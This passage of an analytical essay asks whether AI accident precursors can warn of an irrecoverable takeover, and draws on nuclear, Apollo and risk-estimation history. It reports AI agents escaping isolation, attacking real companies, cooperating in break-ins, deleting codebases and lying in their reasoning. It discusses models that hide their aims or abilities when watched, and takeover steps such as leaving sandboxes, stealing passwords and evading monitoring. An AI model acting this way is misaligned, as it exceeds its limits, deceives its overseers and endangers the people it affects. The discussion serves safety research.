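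Kraus is right that nobody has shown capabilities will jump, but the takeover example shows that a jump isn't necessary. The important question is whether a system's reasons for behaving well disappear once it can win. Nobody can test this directly, because the test would have to give the system a real chance of winning.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to an essay by Yudkowsky, he denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and set standards they cannot yet meet for understanding a model's internal workings. Current methods also train models continuously as they become more capable, so developers do not have to transfer their methods from weak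 systems to very strong ones all at once.

Christiano worries more about whether companies will use what researchers learn. Engineers usually fix a problem because their product fails without the fix. An AI product can be valuable even with unsolved alignment problems, so nothing forces its developer to solve them in time. Christiano thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. The events of 2026 support that distinction. OpenAI's staff learned in May that agents were getting around their isolation, and the difficulty was getting the company to act.

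### Could a system hide its precursors?

Unlike a broken valve, an AI system might hide its faults, behaving well because it expects its developers to react to bad behaviour. Some current models can recognise when they are being tested, and penalising a visible sign of misbehaviour can teach a model to hide it.

A commenter on Barak's essay describes how studying weaker systems could fail. Suppose AI systems above capability level X can reliably hide their intentions, and systems above level Y can take over. If Y is far above X, researchers can catch and study only systems below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. The systems they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they hide badly. If Y is below X, systems will reveal themselves before they can hide reliably, although the first failed takeover attempt could still do great harm.

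No one knows where X and Y lie, and people could move both. Better monitoring raises X, because a system then has to be more capable to escape notice. Better computer security raises Y. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem of this kind, and point out that defenders can examine a system's internals, add several layers of protection and use other AI systems to look for deception. *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of the book in Asterisk, similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a scenario with a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Harms replies that the book also allows for thousands of AI systems waiting for the same moment. The 2026 break-ins slightly support Harms's reply, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated. But some agents refused to join, so AI systems do not always cooperate.

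Christiano adds that developers train models to do impressive things, which selects against models that hide their abilities. Earlier models should therefore do something slightly less remarkable before any model can invent a devastating weapon. This argument works better for hidden abilities than for hidden aims, because a model can score as highly as possible on every task and still have an aim that its developers would reject.

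In the discussion of his essay, Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations. One participant proposed that developers first nearly eliminate failures they already claim to control, such as models lying in their reasoning or deleting codebases. Anthropic's simulations of the harmful-package incident showed that developers were far from meeting this standard in 2026. Another participant warned against making zero the goal, because researchers would then treat every drop in the failure rate as progress, even if the failures were only better hidden.

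### Do lessons last from one model to the next?

Harms writes that gradual progress helps only if the work people do to align AI on Monday is still relevant on Tuesday. A safety rule for a reactor may apply for decades because the reactor barely changes. But AI developers can release several models in a year, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents from January 2026. If a developer releases a new model every three months and takes seven months to find and understand a failure, it will have released two more models by then.

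Some lessons become outdated much faster than others. The rate at which one model deletes files may be useless for predicting how its successor will behave. But a rule that keeps agents in isolated tests off the internet works the same way for any model that cannot break the isolation. The rules most likely to last are those that depend least on how a particular model thinks, although a much more capable model is more likely to get around them.

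Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research as well as AI capabilities, so people may also learn lessons faster. In Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find good alignment methods by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell which of its proposals were right. Christiano thinks checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. This is generally true in research, but it is less certain for alignment, because a method may work on every system people can safely test and still fail on one they can't.

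### What large accidents share with small ones

To overpower people, an AI system would probably first have to do several things that also happen in smaller incidents. It might need to leave its sandbox, steal passwords, avoid monitoring and find other computers to run on. OpenAI's agents did some of these things in 2026 with much less ambitious aims. A rule that prevents one of these actions could therefore help prevent both smaller incidents and a takeover.

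Suppose a takeover requires four independent steps and a system has a 50% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all four is 1 in 16. If a safety rule cuts the chance of one step to 5%, the overall chance falls to 1 in 160, even though nobody has seen the whole sequence. This benefit disappears if the system can find a route that avoids that step. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find such routes, and they compare humanity to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. In the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI gets past many obstacles that people could strengthen in advance, including the security of its own weights and of biological laboratories.

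Kraus also finds the story's human characters implausibly passive. The fictional AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, from the start, but its developer does no real safety testing and nobody connects its cyberattacks with AI. In 2026, by contrast, developers paused tests and training after the summer's break-ins, and the White House set up a task force. However, OpenAI took about nine days to realise that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

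Narayanan and Kapoor think that the way organisations adopt technology is a further safeguard, because a system has to perform reliably in minor roles before anyone gives it an important one. If a robot ignored traffic laws when asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down long before they put it in charge of a factory. They recommend that governments focus on resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected developments, and they would put the main defences around AI systems rather than inside them.

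This is a good account of how a hospital or a bank might adopt AI. It fits the incidents of 2026 less well, because the agents that broke into real companies were still in training or testing and nobody had yet trusted them with an important role. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the essay's broader claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it.

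Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026. According to Stephen Downes, a technology writer who disagrees with them, one of their objections to such intervention is that it restricts people because of anticipated harms rather than demonstrated ones. This objection is reasonable for most technologies, but a government that strictly required demonstrated harm could never act in time to prevent an irrecoverable accident. Precursors partly solve this problem, because a break-in by an AI agent is a demonstrated event even if the catastrophe it might lead to is not.

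Some people who fear AI do not fully accept the argument that we get only one try. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes that systems well short of superintelligence also pose a substantial risk, and he favours relatively incremental measures. If the first dangerous systems are only somewhat more capable than today's systems, we should be able to learn more about them from the accident precursors we see now.

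### Would the first atomic bomb ignite the air?

Before AI, the developers of the atomic bomb also feared an accident they could not undo. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the energy from that fusion heated more air, the reaction could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, soon concluded that this would not happen, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. Bostrom calls that test the first human-made existential risk. Such a reaction turned out to be physically impossible, but the physicists had to decide using what they knew then.

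Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report in August 1946. A reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it, so they calculated the following ratio:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 report, compares the energy that a nitrogen reaction in the air would lose with the energy it would produce. If the ratio of loss to production is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. The report assumes that nitrogen reacts much more readily than was thought likely. Even so, the ratio never fell below about 1.6, and it came that close to 1 only at temperatures far beyond the reach of the bombs being considered. The report also describes another form of energy loss that would widen the margin. It still recommends further work, because the argument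 was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Precursors contributed almost nothing to the decision to test nuclear bombs. No one had seen a small patch of air ignite, and a test that started the reaction might have ignited the whole atmosphere. Scientists had some facts about nuclear reactions from laboratory experiments, but otherwise had to rely on theory and a wide safety margin.

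On 1 March 1954, the same laboratory, Los Alamos, tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its physicists expected the test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released about 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the bomb's lithium, would contribute little, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a potent fusion fuel. Radioactive fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

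The earlier American hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, had used liquid deuterium instead of lithium, so it could not have revealed the mistake, which involved a reaction that occurred only in the next design. The physicists survived their error and could correct it. After Bravo, the United States greatly enlarged the area it closed to shipping during tests.

A single overlooked reaction was less likely to overturn the ignition calculation than the Bravo forecast. The forecast was a best guess that depended on lithium-7 doing very little, while the ignition calculation was an upper limit that would hold even if nitrogen reacted much more readily than expected. When the first accident cannot be undone, people need an argument that sets this kind of limit. AI developers do not yet have one for a highly capable system, because nobody knows which quantity would serve as the safety factor.

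### False alarms of nuclear war

Nuclear war, by contrast, has had many precursors. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Officers waited for the explosion, but none occurred. The radar operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

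On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise entered the live warning system, and screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off before officers found that satellites and radar had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false reports of incoming missiles.

The political scientist Scott Sagan investigated the American record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many more dangerous events than the clean record suggested, and that the military had often learned poorly from them. Causes were ambiguous, people left things out of their reports for fear of blame, and secrecy kept lessons from those who could have used them. Sagan also found that extra safeguards could create new dangers. In the 1980 alarms, for example, the chip corrupted a message meant to check that the communication lines were working.

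These events did lead to some rules. After 1979, the Air Force built a separate site for testing so that exercises would not run on the computers that gave real warnings. But a similar confusion between a test and an attack had occurred in 1962, so the rule could have come 17 years earlier. In 2026, Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake when they attacked real companies that they had described as simulated.

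While the military was learning, people were protected mostly by a safety margin it had built in beforehand. A warning from one system was not enough to justify a launch, since officers could compare it with independent sensors, and Soviet missiles would take about half an hour to arrive. The false alarms tested this margin, but nobody could tell from them how likely it was to fail. Officers who dismissed an alarm on a quiet day in 1979 might have judged the same screens differently during a crisis.

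### Leaks in the Apollo quarantine

Before the Moon landings, some scientists worried that returning astronauts and rocks might carry microbes that could spread on Earth. NASA thought this very unlikely but built a laboratory in Houston to isolate the crew and samples.

The quarantine began to leak as soon as Apollo 11 landed in the Pacific in July 1969. A swimmer opened the capsule's hatch to pass isolation suits to the astronauts, which let air escape. NASA could have lifted the capsule onto the ship with the hatch closed, but considered that more dangerous for the crew. The historian Dagomar Degroot reported in 2023 that equipment at the laboratory also failed repeatedly and exposed about two dozen workers to lunar material, who then had to join the quarantine.

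The leaks were useful precursors because they showed that the containment was unreliable, and NASA could have used them to design a better laboratory for later missions. But if the Moon had harboured a dangerous microbe, the first leak might have released it. Earth was safe because the Moon was lifeless, as most scientists had expected from its lack of air and surface water. NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14.

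AI developers have also relied on containment that leaked. The damage in 2026 was limited partly because the agents had limited abilities and were not trying to do more, but no one had designed either of these as a safeguard. NASA at least had a good theoretical reason to think that what it was containing was probably harmless.

Apollo also shows how people weigh a remote catastrophe against an immediate danger. The astronauts might have been hurt while being lifted by crane, an accident everyone could picture. A developer deciding whether to halt a valuable training run faces the same temptation to give too much weight to the more familiar loss.

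### What survivors cannot have seen

The clean record of the past may be misleading in another way. No one can look back and find an accident that killed everyone, since there would be nobody to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this biases estimates of catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happens with probability P and people survive it with probability Q, the share of survivors who have one in their past is:

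PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors only 10% of the time. About 500 planets have no catastrophe. Of the other 500, about 50 have survivors. Historians comparing records from the 550 surviving planets would find that 9% of the planets had a catastrophe, and might conclude that the risk was 9% instead of 50%.

The effect could also hide how fragile the present situation is. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) argues that survivors are more likely to live in a world where a natural catastrophe is overdue and a small human action could set it off. However, he estimates that in most plausible cases the effect shortens the Earth's habitable future by only a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years.

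Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way. Thomas's main argument is that survival is evidence that the risk is low, and that this evidence cancels the effect of the missing records.

To see how this works, compare the 1,000 dangerous planets with 1,000 safer ones, where the chance of a catastrophe is only 10%.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
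|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 900 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Nobody left | 450 | 90 |

People who know only that their planet has had no catastrophe should think it 1.8 times as likely to be safe as dangerous (900 planets to 500), if they previously had no reason to favour either. If catastrophes never killed everyone, there would still be 900 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones without a catastrophe, so a clean record would be equally strong evidence of safety.

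The shadow appears if people take their survival for granted and compare only the share of survivors with clean records. That share is 99% on the safer planets and 91% on the dangerous ones, so a clean record would hardly distinguish them. But this comparison ignores how many planets survive, which is 910 in the safer group and only 550 in the dangerous one. Thomas's argument seems right about this kind of case, although philosophers still disagree about how people should treat evidence, such as their own survival, when they would not be alive without it.

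Even if the anthropic shadow does not exist, a short record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. After n independent trials without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk per trial is about 3/n. If no AI system has yet been able to overpower humanity, then n is zero for the accident that matters most, and decades of harmless software would not increase it.

When some people feared that particle accelerators might create something that would destroy the Earth, physicists could use natural collisions as additional trials. As Bostrom notes, cosmic rays have long caused more energetic collisions than accelerators do. The Earth has survived these collisions, and physicists have also cited the survival of the Moon and of dense stars, whose destruction people could have observed. AI developers have no comparable record, because no natural process has been running highly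 capable AI agents for billions of years.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Without a record of trials, developers have to rely more heavily on arguments that their systems are safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low estimate from such an argument can be misleading. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory behind it might be false, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability is:

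P(accident) = P(accident if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford conference that the chance of a black-hole disaster there was below 10^−40. Suppose there was a one in a million chance that his reasoning was flawed and, if it was, a one in a billion chance of disaster. The total would be about 10^−15, or 10^25 times the original figure. That risk might still be acceptable, but the 10^−40 calculation would no longer be the reason for accepting it.

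For an AI example, suppose a developer argues that the chance of an irrecoverable accident from a new model is one in a billion. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the accident if it is. The total is:

0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

This is one in 100,000, about 10,000 times the developer's estimate. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would make almost no difference. The developer would do better to reduce the chance of a flaw, or to add a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong. A tenfold improvement in either would cut the total to about one in a million.

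A second argument for safety can help even more if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the risk falls to about one in 10 million. But two arguments can fail for the same reason, like the two generators that stop because of the same contaminated fuel. If both arguments depend on the model's reasoning trace being honest, and there is a 0.5% chance that it is not, the risk is about one in 200,000, so adding the second argument only halves it.

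The numbers in such an example are guesses, and the chance of an accident given a flawed argument is the hardest to guess. Ord and colleagues' method is still useful for deciding what to check. Precursors can help with this because they can expose a false premise long before the conclusion is tested. Anthropic's argument that its 2026 hacking tests were safe included the premise that the models had no internet access. A routine network check, or one blocked connection to a real company, would have shown that this premise was false.
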